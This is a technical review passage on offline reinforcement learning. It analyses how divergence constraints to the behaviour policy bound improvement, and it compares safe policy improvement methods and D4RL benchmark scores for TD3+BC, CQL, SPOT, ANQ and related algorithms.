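The theorem in *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* established that a cloning term can keep a policy below the best one, but not how far below. Mao and colleagues prove a limit that depends on the size of the divergence. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R_max, and let J(π) be a policy's expected return. If either KL(π‖π_β) or KL(π_β‖π) is at most 2ε, or the total variation between the two policies is at most √ε, then

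J(π) ≤ J(π_β) + 2R_max√ε/(1−γ)².

If ε is small enough, a policy that stays near a bad behaviour policy can't be good, even when the data contain the best action in every state.

### From action probabilities to returns

The proof starts from the performance-difference lemma, which compares the returns of two policies through the advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). This is the value of action a minus the average value of the actions that π takes in state s. The lemma states that

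J(π_β) − J(π) = [1/(1−γ)]·E[Σₐ π_β(a|s)·A^π(s,a)],

where the average is over the states that the behaviour policy visits, with later visits discounted. Each time the behaviour policy acts, it gains or loses the advantage of its action relative to π, and these differences add up to the whole gap in return.

Since V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions of π, the inner sum equals

Σₐ [π_β(a|s) − π(a|s)]·Q^π(s,a).

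No Q-value can exceed R_max/(1−γ), and the absolute differences in probability sum to twice the total variation (TV). Therefore

|J(π) − J(π_β)| ≤ [2R_max/(1−γ)²]·E[TV(π,π_β)].

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), holds for both directions of KL, so a KL of 2ε limits the total variation to √ε, which completes the proof. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of decisions, and the other from how much a single decision can affect the return.

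The new policy has to be close to the behaviour policy in the states that the behaviour policy visits, not in those that the new policy would reach. This is convenient because the dataset is a sample of those visited states, although it usually counts early and late steps equally instead of discounting the later ones. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that limiting the average KL across these states is enough, because the average of the square roots of the KLs never exceeds the square root of the average KL. A policy could therefore diverge widely in a few states and hardly at all elsewhere. Singh and colleagues derive a separate limit for datasets in which the variety of actions differs between states.

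The constant in the bound is twice as large as it needs to be. In each state, the differences π_β − π sum to zero over actions, so subtracting the same number from every Q-value doesn't change the sum of (π_β − π)Q. Subtracting half of R_max/(1−γ) leaves values with magnitude at most half of R_max/(1−γ), which halves the bound.

### Is the bound tight?

With γ = 0.99, the bound allows an improvement of 20,000·√ε·R_max. No return can exceed 100·R_max, so the bound limits improvement only when √ε is below 0.005, or 0.01 with the smaller constant. A total variation of 0.005 means moving half a percentage point of probability between actions in each state. The corresponding KL is 0.00005 nats.

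Policies trained in practice can be much further from the data. In the rare-action example, the best policy under BRAC's penalty at α = 0.2 has a reverse KL of 2.31, for which the bound would allow an improvement of about 21,500·R_max. TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so its total variation from a Gaussian behaviour policy is 1, the maximum, even if it always chooses the mean action. The lemma does not cover Fisher divergence, and a similar result for it would be of little use because Fisher divergence barely changes when probability shifts between well-separated clusters.

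How much such a small change in the policy can affect the return depends on the task. Suppose the agent faces the rare-action choice at every step and its actions never affect later states. At γ = 0.99, the behaviour policy's return is 5. Raising the good action's probability by 0.005 in every state adds only 0.5 to the return, while the bound would allow 100.

Now suppose that the agent starts in a room with no reward, and can either stay or leave for a place that pays 1 at every step from then on. If x is the probability of leaving at each step, the return is

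99x / (0.01 + 0.99x).

A behaviour policy that leaves with probability 0.001 has a return of 9.0. Raising the probability to 0.006, again a change of 0.005, gives a return of 37.3. The gain of 28 is more than half of the 50 that the smaller constant allows, and the reverse KL is only 0.006 nats. If the behaviour policy never leaves, a very small increase in x gives 99 percent of the allowed gain. A bound that covers every task therefore needs the factor of 1/(1−γ)².

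The lemma supports Mao and colleagues' point that the quality of the behaviour policy matters, since any improvement starts from that policy. But it doesn't determine how a constrained method will score on a particular dataset, which takes experiments to find out. In *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, two methods with an implicit density constraint ended with a much smaller reverse KL than a support-constrained method and performed worse.

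### The exact limit for a single decision

The rare-action example has no later states, so the largest possible improvement can be calculated exactly. If the policy takes the good action with probability q, its reverse KL is

q·ln(q/0.05) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/0.95).

With a budget of 0.5 nats, q can rise from 0.05 to about 0.38. Pinsker's inequality alone would allow a total variation of 0.5, so q could reach 0.55. Mao and colleagues' bound has a larger constant and, at γ = 0, would allow an improvement of 1, so it rules nothing out.

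Pinsker's inequality is loose here because it takes no account of how rare the good action is. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) gives an alternative that does:

improvement ≤ √(2·Var·KL) + (2/3)·range·KL.

Var is the variance of the action values under the behaviour policy, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in the example, and the range of values is 1. The table compares the highest probability of the good action under each calculation:

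| Reverse-KL budget (nats) | Exact | Variance bound | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variance bound is close to the exact answer for small budgets but looser than Pinsker's for larger ones. It also implies that a small budget allows little improvement in a state where the recorded actions all have nearly the same value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a similar square-root limit for language models, in which the spread of rewards under the original model replaces their maximum.

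The lemma treats the two directions of KL alike, although they allow different policies. With a divergence limit of 0.5, the probability of the good action can reach 0.50 under forward KL, 0.38 under reverse KL, and only 0.20 under χ².

These limits all assume a fixed reference policy. If training instead takes a step of at most 0.5 nats, makes the result the new reference and repeats, the good action's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.38, then to 0.86 and then to 1. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) proves that two such steps can also reach policies that no single step reaches, whatever its strength. The proof uses squared distance, as in TD3+BC, and a fixed critic. But a chain of short steps can end far from the data, where the critic may be wrong.

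### BEAR's bound and the critic's errors

Mao and colleagues' lemma concerns the true returns of policies, so it does not show whether training will find a good policy within the limit. For BEAR, Kumar and colleagues analysed the restriction and the critic's errors together. They defined Π as the set of policies the Bellman target may use and measured two of its properties.

The suboptimality constant, α(Π), is the most value that one Bellman update can lose in any state because Π excludes the best policy, assuming the next state's values are correct. It is zero if Π contains an optimal policy. It is unrelated to the penalty weight α.

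The concentrability coefficient, C(Π), measures how much more often policies in Π may visit a state than that state appears in the data. It takes the largest ratio of these two frequencies at each future time step and computes a weighted average across the steps. If one policy collected the data and Π contains only that policy, C(Π) is 1. It can be infinite if some policy in Π reaches states that are missing from the data.

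As training continues, the average gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value is at most

[γ/(1−γ)²]·C(Π)·E[max over π in Π of E_π[δ(s,a)]] + α(Π)/(1−γ),

where δ(s,a) bounds the critic's fitting error for an action in every round of training, and the outer average is over the states in the data.

Enlarging Π can lower α(Π), because the set may then include a better policy. But it can also raise C(Π), as well as the maximum over δ, because the policy may choose the actions with the largest errors. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the critic's error by 9,900·C(Π) and the suboptimality constant by 100. (The proof in the appendix has 2γ in place of γ, which would double the first multiplier.)

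Suppose an earlier decision leads to the rare-action state and Π contains all policies with a reverse KL of at most 0.5. The best of these policies takes the good action with probability 0.38, so α(Π) is about 0.62. Under the theorem, the loss could be 62, but the real loss is 0.62 because the episode ends after that choice. If Π instead allows any action with a probability of at least 0.05 in the data, α(Π) is zero.

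Kumar and colleagues also bound C(Π) for sets of this second kind. Let t be the probability threshold, and let f be the behaviour policy's visit frequency for the rarest state that permitted actions can reach. Then C(Π) is at most

1 + γ(1−t)/[(1−γ)f]

times its value for the behaviour policy. With t = 0.05 and f = 0.01, this factor is about 9,400. The result shows that restricting the support keeps the error finite, but the number is too large to help anyone choose between constraints.

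More recent theory often requires the data to cover only one target policy instead of every policy in a set. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy under the KL penalty. The reference policy in that penalty can differ from the behaviour policy, but the data must include the reference policy's actions in the states that the optimal policy visits. In the rare-action example, a policy can take the good action at most 20 times as often as the behaviour policy does, so the coverage is finite even though the behaviour policy earns only 0.05. By this measure, a low average return is not itself an obstacle to learning.

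A small gridworld illustrates the two sources of error in BEAR's bound. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-left one, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right corner and only occasionally explores. Kumar and colleagues map the error in the Q-values for three choices of Π:

- **All policies.** Large errors spread from actions that are rare in the data to states that the data cover well.
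- **The behaviour policy alone.** Less error spreads, but the values are those of a policy that goes to the wrong corner, so they are far from optimal.
- **Policies restricted to actions with enough support in the data.** The errors remain mostly in the poorly covered region, and the restriction itself costs little.

The second case is an extreme density constraint that allows no divergence from the behaviour policy. The gridworld therefore shows why it helps to allow some divergence when that policy is poor, but it does not compare a moderate KL penalty with a support constraint.

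### Closeness as protection against getting worse

The derivation of Mao and colleagues' lemma bounds the absolute difference between the learned policy's return and the behaviour policy's. A policy that stays close to the behaviour policy therefore can't be much better or much worse than it. This matters when the existing policy already works and a bad replacement would do harm, as in a hospital.

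However, a density constraint protects against a fall in return only as loosely as it limits improvement. If the behaviour policy leaves the unrewarded room with probability 0.006 and training lowers this to 0.001, the return falls from 37.3 to 9.0 at a reverse KL of 0.003 nats.

Achiam and colleagues obtain a tighter range by using the advantages of the new policy's actions. They first estimate the improvement as if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. They then add and subtract a correction for the change in states, which is

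[2γ/(1−γ)²]·ε_A·E[TV(π,π_β)],

where ε_A is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. In the room example, when the probability of leaving rises from 0.001 to 0.006, the estimated improvement is 41.0 and the correction is 40.6. The true improvement must therefore lie between about 0.4 and 82. This range rules out a loss, which total variation alone cannot do, but it relies on the true advantages. Offline, they have to come from the critic.

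Safe policy improvement aims to use limited data to find a policy whose return is, with high probability, no lower than the behaviour policy's minus a small tolerance. Kumar and colleagues prove such a guarantee for CQL in the tabular case. The tolerance is a bound on the error due to limited data, minus the policy's improvement in the model built from the records. If the improvement exceeds this bound, the policy is better than the behaviour policy with high probability.

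The error in a state is proportional to

√(number of actions / number of records)·√(χ² + 1).

In the rare-action example, always taking the good action has a χ² of 19, so the error is √20, or about 4.5, times as large as for the behaviour policy. If there are 1,000 records, fifty contain the good action, and the formula gives the same error as those fifty would give without the χ² factor. There is good reason to penalise the divergence in this example, because it measures how little of the data is relevant to the new policy.

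But this reason weakens as the dataset grows, because the error shrinks while CQL's penalty at a fixed α does not. Kumar and colleagues note that a smaller α is then enough for an improvement.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and a learned policy otherwise. The guaranteed improvement includes a term proportional to α(1−λ)·χ², minus an error due to limited data. Here χ² is the learned policy's divergence from the data. For a given learned policy, imitating the behaviour policy more often (a larger λ) therefore reduces the first term.

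*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) bases the restriction on the number of records instead. Its algorithm, SPIBB, copies the behaviour policy's probability for any action with fewer than N records in a state, and gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. With N = 20 and 1,000 records of the rare-action state, both actions have enough records, so the policy always takes the good one. With 100 records, only about five contain the good action, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.05.

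For a gridworld with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, the theory's sufficient condition for a tolerance of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence is about 8 million records of every action in every state. The experiments used far lower thresholds, such as 10 and 20. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to find the required threshold by binary search for a chosen tolerance and confidence.

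Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 randomly generated datasets for each setting, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1 percent. In the gridworld, the behaviour policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Without any constraint, choosing the best policy in a model estimated from the data improved on the behaviour policy on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies. Some actions appeared only once or twice even in large datasets, and the algorithm favoured those that had looked good by chance. SPIBB avoided almost all of these failures.

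A variant of SPIBB may lower the probability of rarely recorded actions but never raise it. It outperformed the original in most of the tests and was safer, although SPIBB's proof of safety does not cover it. This suggests that much of the protection comes from not raising the probability of rarely recorded actions, rather than from preserving the behaviour policy's probabilities. The original did slightly better when a uniformly random policy, instead of the one that SPIBB copied, generated the data.

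They then varied the quality of the behaviour policy in random environments with 50 states. When that policy was close to random, unconstrained learning was safe and performed better on average, while SPIBB stayed too close to the policy on small datasets and caught up only on larger ones. When the behaviour policy was close to optimal, only the two SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs.

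Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees of safe improvement largely concern offline problems in tabular environments, which are small enough for an algorithm to count how often each action appears. They prove related results for online learning with neural networks, where each update stays near the current policy.

A guarantee relative to the behaviour policy also relies on that policy being acceptable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which uses the dataset and knowledge of which states are unsafe to restrict the policy to actions that are safe with high probability. Combining the shield with safe policy improvement raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly when there was little data.

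## On which datasets has the constraint cost performance?

If closeness to the data holds a policy back, density-constrained methods should trail looser ones on poor data and match them on expert data. Mao and colleagues report scores on all fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, in their revised version. They compare TD3+BC and CQL with SPOT, which uses a support constraint, and with their own method, ANQ, which limits value targets to actions near the recorded ones. These are average normalised scores over the three robots:

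| Dataset | TD3+BC | CQL | SPOT | ANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| Medium | 63.8 | 57.8 | 76.9 | 81.9 |
| Medium-replay | 62.4 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Medium-expert | 99.6 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 104.3 |
| Expert | 104.9 | 100.4 | 105.2 | 106.4 |

SPOT's total score over the fifteen datasets is 126.7 points higher than TD3+BC's, and all but 0.4 of those points come from the random, medium and medium-replay data. This is the expected pattern, but it could also arise because all four methods already score close to 100 on the two better kinds of data, which leaves little room for any of them to outscore the others.

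### Random data

The averages for random data hide large differences between robots. The last column below gives the highest score among the fourteen methods for which Mao and colleagues list results on these datasets:

| Random dataset | TD3+BC | CQL | SPOT | ANQ | Highest of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11.0 | 17.5 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| Hopper | 8.5 | 7.9 | 23.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
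| Walker2d | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 12.8 |

On Hopper, four methods score between 31.0 and 31.3, with almost no variation between random seeds. D4RL's reference returns for this robot are about −20 for random actions and 3,234 for the expert, so a score of 31 is a return of roughly 990. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so standing still for a whole episode would score about 31. These methods have probably learned to stand, which is better than falling over, but random data may contain little from which to learn hopping.

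The same behaviour would score about 22 on Walker2d, but no method's average score is that high. SPOT does slightly worse than CQL there, so a looser constraint does not help on every random dataset. ANQ's average of 11.2 has a standard deviation of 9.5 over five seeds.

HalfCheetah is the clearest case of the constraint reducing performance. On the original version of its random dataset, SAC with no constraint scored 30.5, close to the best result in the table. If the data can support a score of about 30, TD3+BC loses some 20 points to its constraint or to other features of the algorithm. The remaining 70 points between TD3+BC and an expert can't be attributed in the same way, since no method has recovered them. Fujimoto and Gu found that TD3 without the cloning term also performed reasonably well on some of the random datasets, which is consistent with the constraint being unnecessary there.

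However, density-constrained methods differ widely in performance. On the original HalfCheetah data, Fujimoto and Gu list 10.2 for TD3+BC, 23.5 for BRAC with the penalty in the actor alone, and 32.2 for Fisher-BRC. BRAC may beat TD3+BC here because reverse KL lets the policy move further where the recorded actions vary more, and random actions vary widely. It may also help that BRAC executes the best of ten sampled actions. But BRAC has no such lead on the other robots. It scores 11.1 on Hopper and 0.8 on Walker2d, compared with 11.0 and 1.4 for TD3+BC.

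Reported scores for a single method can vary widely. CQL's inventors reported 35.4 on random HalfCheetah data. Fujimoto and Gu got 21.7 when they ran the inventors' code, and Mao and colleagues list 17.5 on the revised dataset. This 18-point spread is larger than the gap between TD3+BC and SPOT.

### Expert data diluted with random data

Mixtures of random and expert data come closer to the case in which good actions are present but rare. Fujimoto and Gu took half the transitions from each of D4RL's original random and expert datasets and trained three methods on the result, with five seeds. The table compares two of them with their scores on the full expert dataset:

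| Robot | CQL, expert | CQL, half random | TD3+BC, expert | TD3+BC, half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 82.4 | 73.3 | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Hopper | 111.2 | 110.8 | 112.2 | 112.2 |
| Walker2d | 103.8 | 100.3 | 105.7 | 28.8 |

Replacing half the expert data with random data roughly halves the average quality of the recorded actions, but TD3+BC's scores barely fell on two robots. On Walker2d, TD3+BC lost 77 points and Fisher-BRC fell to 32.0, while CQL was barely affected. Fujimoto and Gu suggest that this happened because behaviour cloning did poorly on Walker2d's expert data, scoring 56.0. But TD3+BC did well on that same data before half of it was replaced.

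In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL's score fell on HalfCheetah and Walker2d as the share of random data rose. Zhang and colleagues built datasets of a million transitions for each robot they tested, of which 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent were random and the rest expert. They trained CQL for a million updates with four seeds per dataset.

Part of that fall could come from having fewer expert records rather than from the constraint. But on the same HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets, the score declined much more slowly with Zhang and colleagues' modified CQL, which gives more weight to uncommon kinds of data, so the data still contained enough information for a better policy than the one CQL found. On Hopper the two methods scored similarly, and the modified one was only slightly ahead at 90 percent random data.

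Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that these mixtures are not simply a larger version of the rare-action example, with one good action for every nine bad ones in each state. They applied k-means, an algorithm that groups similar records, to the mixtures with 90 percent random data, without labels showing which policy had produced each record. For HalfCheetah, one of the two groups contained about 95 percent of the expert transitions and no random ones. The separation was almost as clean for Walker2d. This is what one would expect if the two policies visit different states, because a robot that moves at random never reaches running speed. It does not prove that they do, because the algorithm used actions and rewards as well as states.

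When the robot is at full speed, then, nearly every recorded action may be an expert's, and a density constraint would do no harm. The two policies would conflict mainly near the start of an episode, where both begin, and the conflict can be much more severe there than the overall ratio implies. If a random walker falls after 20 steps and an expert walks for 1,000, a dataset with equal numbers of steps from each has fifty random starts for every expert one. This might explain TD3+BC's trouble on Walker2d, but Hopper's episodes also end when the robot falls, and TD3+BC lost no performance there.

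Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with more methods. They mixed random and expert data at several ratios, again with a total of a million transitions, and trained CQL, SPOT, ANQ and implicit Q-learning (IQL) with five seeds. IQL has a sample constraint, meaning its value targets use only recorded actions. ANQ generally scored highest, and its lead grew as the expert share fell. Mao and colleagues attribute CQL's weakness to the low average quality of the data. They think SPOT does poorly because it needs an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to obtain when the data mixes two very different policies.

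This comparison is fairer to CQL than most because Mao and colleagues tried penalty weights (α) of 5, 10, 20 and 30 and kept the best result for each dataset, whereas IQL ran at its recommended settings. But even a weight of 5 may have been too large. In the tabular analysis of CQL, the policy can take a good action every time only if α is at most half the product of the action's share of the data and its advantage in value. For an action worth 100 more than the alternative, the limit is 5 when the action makes up 10 percent of the records and 2.5 when it makes up 5 percent. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but a search that goes no lower than 5 could miss the best setting on the most diluted data.

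### Imbalanced datasets

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested the problem on a larger scale, with 72 datasets in which most trajectories have low returns. They used the three D4RL robots and Ant. In each dataset, 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent of the trajectories came from a medium or expert policy, and the rest were random. They built each of the 32 combinations of robot, policy and percentage twice, once with similar starting states and once with diverse ones, and added eight smaller datasets. They trained CQL, IQL and TD3+BC with three seeds.

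When most trajectories in a dataset had low returns, the three algorithms did not improve substantially on the dataset's average return. Their scores were significantly lower still when the starting states were diverse. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, which penalises departures from every recorded action equally and so mostly holds the policy to the bad ones. They support this by showing that all three did better when training gave more weight to the better data.

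IQL's presence on that list complicates the explanation, because its value targets contain no density constraint. It does train its final policy by cloning recorded actions, with more weight on those to which the critic assigns high values. Mao and colleagues point out that such methods often fail to suppress bad actions when these dominate the data. Imbalance therefore seems to harm any method that clones the data in some form, not only those that penalise a divergence.

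The smaller datasets contain 50,000 transitions each, a twentieth of the usual number. No method beat a random policy when only 1 or 5 percent of the trajectories were good, so Hong and colleagues reported only the datasets with 10 percent. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 1 percent of such a dataset is half an episode of good behaviour and 5 percent is two and a half. The methods probably failed because the data contained too little information about good behaviour, which loosening the constraint would not fix.

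Hong and colleagues summarise their results with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores across many datasets. It pools datasets with 1 percent good trajectories and datasets with 50 percent, so readers cannot tell from it at what ratio the algorithms begin to fail. The ratios are also not comparable with those of the other two mixture experiments, because Hong and colleagues count trajectories, while the other experiments count transitions. If random episodes last 20 steps and expert ones 1,000, a dataset with 1 percent expert trajectories gets about a third of its transitions from the expert.

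### Medium and medium-replay data

Most of the large gaps in Mao and colleagues' results are on the medium and medium-replay datasets:

| Dataset | TD3+BC | CQL | SPOT | ANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 48.3 | 47.0 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Hopper medium | 59.3 | 53.0 | 86.0 | 100.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 83.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 44.6 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
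| Hopper medium-replay | 60.9 | 88.7 | 100.2 | 101.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 81.8 | 81.8 | 91.6 | 92.7 |

ANQ leads TD3+BC by about 41 points on each of the Hopper datasets but trails it slightly on Walker2d medium. On the expert datasets, the two are never more than 4 points apart.

The largest gap is, surprisingly, on Hopper medium, whose data are not especially poor. *Expert or Not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) reports an average reward of 3.10 per step for this dataset, compared with 3.61 for Hopper's expert data. The medium policy hops nearly as well as the expert while it is upright, so its low return must come mainly from falling early. TD3+BC's score of 59.3 is a return of about 1,910, so at 3.10 per step the robot would last about 616 of the 1,000 possible steps. ANQ's score corresponds to 3.26 per step over a full episode. Most of the difference between the two methods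 may therefore come from a few states in which one wrong action leads to a fall.

The result also depends on the version of the data. TD3+BC scores 40 points lower on the revised version of Hopper medium than on the original, a difference about as large as ANQ's gain over TD3+BC. Fujimoto and Gu tuned α on the original, which may explain some of the difference.

The scores also do not consistently follow the type of constraint. On Hopper medium, BCQ and BEAR, which Mao and colleagues class with SPOT as support-constrained, score 59.4 and 51.8, no better than TD3+BC. Among methods with a sample constraint, IQL scores 66.2 and OneStep, which improves on the behaviour policy only once, scores 87.5. The diffusion method BDPO, which has a reverse KL penalty, is an even stronger counterexample. Its scores on the three medium-replay datasets total 255.1, compared with 249.7 for ANQ and 244.0 for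 SPOT.

AntMaze scores don't follow constraint type either. TD3+BC scores at most 0.2 in the medium and large mazes, and the support-constrained BCQ and BEAR never exceed 8 there either. CQL, which is density-constrained like TD3+BC, scores 59.0 and 46.6 in the two medium tasks. Density constraints in general therefore can't explain TD3+BC's failure in those tasks. In the large mazes, however, CQL drops to 16.4 and 3.2, well below IQL, SPOT and ANQ, which all score at least 35.

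### Experiments that change only the constraint

The methods in these comparisons differ in far more than their constraints. ANQ, for example, trains its critic without the actor's actions and then obtains its policy by weighted cloning of improved actions. Their tuning also differs. Mao and colleagues chose ANQ's constraint weight from two values, 0.1 and 5. All fifteen TD3+BC scores they list are identical to those that Fujimoto and Gu published for the revised datasets without further tuning.

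Varying the strength of the constraint within one algorithm is a better test. Asadulaev and colleagues trained TD3+BC with twelve values of α and three seeds. As α increased, which weakens the cloning term, scores rose on the lower-quality datasets and fell or stayed the same on the high-quality ones. The data and the rest of the algorithm did not change, so the stronger constraint must have caused the lower scores on the poor data. Those datasets must therefore have contained enough information to do better.

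This doesn't mean that the best constraint on poor data is none. TD3 without the cloning term failed on the medium-replay datasets too.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the form of the penalty fixed and changed its reference policy. They sorted the trajectories in each of the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d by return, and cloned three policies, one each from the best, middle and worst 5 percent. Then they trained TD3 with a penalty on the distance from one of these clones instead of from the recorded actions.

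The policy constrained to the best clone beat the policy constrained to the worst on all four datasets, and each trained policy matched or outperformed its own reference. A bad reference limited the policy's performance even though the dataset included far better behaviour. If the penalty had been too weak to matter, all three policies should have performed about equally well. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since ordinary TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the average of the data, not its worst twentieth.

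For CQL there is no equally clean experiment here. Zhang and colleagues varied a setting δ that multiplies the upward push on recorded actions by 1 + δ, and tested five values from 0.25 to 4 on Hopper medium and Walker2d medium-replay. With a small δ the policy performed poorly, and with a large one the Q-values grew without limit and the return dropped to about zero. They describe δ as controlling how conservative the method is. But in the tabular case, setting the derivative of the modified loss to zero gives

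Q(s,a) = y − α[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 − δ].

Every action's value rises by the same αδ, so the ranking of actions within a state and the penalty for taking a rare one do not change. The effect of δ is equivalent to a constant bonus at every step. In tasks that end when the robot falls, such a bonus, like the one in Fisher-BRC, favours staying upright. That could be why Zhang and colleagues' full method scored 96.8 on the original Hopper medium data when CQL scored 58.0, in which case the difference would have nothing to do with closeness to the data.

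### Measuring a dataset before training

The right constraint strength depends on the data, so it would help to measure a dataset's quality before training. Average return, the obvious measure, can be the same for uniformly mediocre data and for a mixture of terrible and excellent trajectories.

Hong and colleagues use the positive-sided variance of returns, or RPSV, to make this distinction. If G is a trajectory's return and Ḡ the average over the dataset, then

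RPSV = E[max(G − Ḡ, 0)²].

Only trajectories with better-than-average returns contribute to a dataset's RPSV. It is zero when every trajectory has the same return and high when a few trajectories are very good. Hong and colleagues take a high value as a sign that there is room to improve.

RPSV is harder to interpret when good trajectories are very rare. In the rare-action example, it equals p(1−p)² for a good action with share p, which peaks when p is one third. It is 0.125 when half the records are good, 0.045 at 5 percent and 0.005 at 0.5 percent. A low value can mean either that the data contain nothing better than the average or that the better behaviour is extremely rare. RPSV is also computed only from whole trajectories, so it would miss useful pieces that lie in different walks of a maze dataset.

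Asadulaev and colleagues propose the Bellman-Wasserstein distance (BWD), which measures how far the recorded behaviour is from random behaviour. They first train a critic, Q_β, to estimate the value of the behaviour policy. Then they pair each recorded action a with a random action a′ in the same state, at a cost of

Q_β(s,a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²,

and use two small networks to estimate the total cost of the cheapest pairing, with some smoothing. A higher BWD is supposed to indicate better data. The calculation takes about ten minutes on an older graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

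As a standard of comparison, they average the scores of seven offline algorithms on each dataset, including cloning, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL. On datasets that they collected at seven levels of quality per robot, BWD correlated with this average more strongly than the alternatives did. Their results for Hopper's standard datasets are less encouraging:

| Hopper dataset | Average of seven algorithms | Reward per step | Average Q_β | BWD |
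|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 0.84 | 10 | 22 |
| Medium | 62.2 | 3.10 | 238 | 306 |
| Medium-replay | 75.9 | 2.38 | 129 | 238 |
| Medium-expert | 92.8 | 3.36 | 277 | 357 |
| Expert | 99.8 | 3.61 | 348 | 391 |

For Hopper, BWD, the average reward and the average Q_β all rank medium above medium-replay, although the algorithms learn more from medium-replay. The three measures agree on the order of the five datasets for each robot, and that order is wrong only for Hopper. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance between two of Hopper's three-dimensional actions is at most 12, while the values in the cost are often in the hundreds, so BWD mostly reflects Q_β.

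The error on Hopper matters most for choosing a constraint. Medium-replay has the lower average reward but supports the better policies, presumably because it contains good actions among many bad ones. A user who relied on any of these three measures would judge it the worse dataset and would not see that a policy could do much better by moving away from the average behaviour.

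## Why can one constraint strength fail across different states?

TD3+BC, BRAC and CQL usually apply one constraint strength to every state in the dataset. But the variety of recorded actions can differ sharply between states, and Singh and colleagues call such a dataset heteroskedastic. In their example, almost every driver stops at a red light, while at a highway merge some drivers join quickly and safely and many hesitate or merge dangerously. A policy trained on this data should copy the drivers at the light but be selective about which ones it follows at the merge.

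Singh and colleagues point out that if there were only one state, tuning the constraint strength would be enough. In the rare-action example, a reverse-KL penalty with α = 0.1 lets the policy take the good action 99.9 percent of the time. Using a single α becomes a problem when another state needs a larger one.

### A maze with wide rooms and narrow hallways

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the conflict in a 24-by-16 grid, where narrow hallways connect wide rooms. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and receives a reward of 1 only at the goal. The data cover all states about equally. In the hallways, the behaviour policy always moves toward the goal. In the rooms, it moves away from the exit 80 percent of the time. If the other four actions share the remaining 20 percent equally, the correct one has a probability of 5 percent, as in the rare-action example.

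CQL and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a weighted form of cloning similar to AWAC, were each trained with a range of constraint strengths, and the resulting policies were run in the maze to find the best strength. None of the policies reached the goal. Under a strong constraint, the policies copied the data too closely to get through the rooms. Under a weak one, they hit the hallway walls more often and got stuck there.

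The rooms require a very small α because a single wrong step lowers the return so little. With γ = 0.99, a cell 50 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.6, and a step in the wrong direction adds two moves and lowers the return by about 0.012. The largest α at which tabular CQL would always take the good action is about 0.0003 in the rooms, compared with 0.025 in the rare-action example.

If the critic stored a separate value for each state and action, an α this small would also work in the hallways, since CQL lowers the value of a never-recorded action without limit at any positive α. The maze's critic instead represents each cell by a vector of 50 random numbers, smoothed so that neighbouring cells have similar vectors. Values learned in a room can therefore carry over to a hallway, where the same action hits a wall, and offsetting the error takes a larger α. The conflict thus depends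 on the critic generalising between states, as every neural critic does.

The right constraint strength depends on how biased the recorded actions are in each room of the maze, as well as how varied they are. Under reverse KL and χ², a policy can already move further from the data where the recorded actions vary more, even with a fixed α. In the maze, this extra freedom is too small to overcome the data's strong bias toward the wrong direction.

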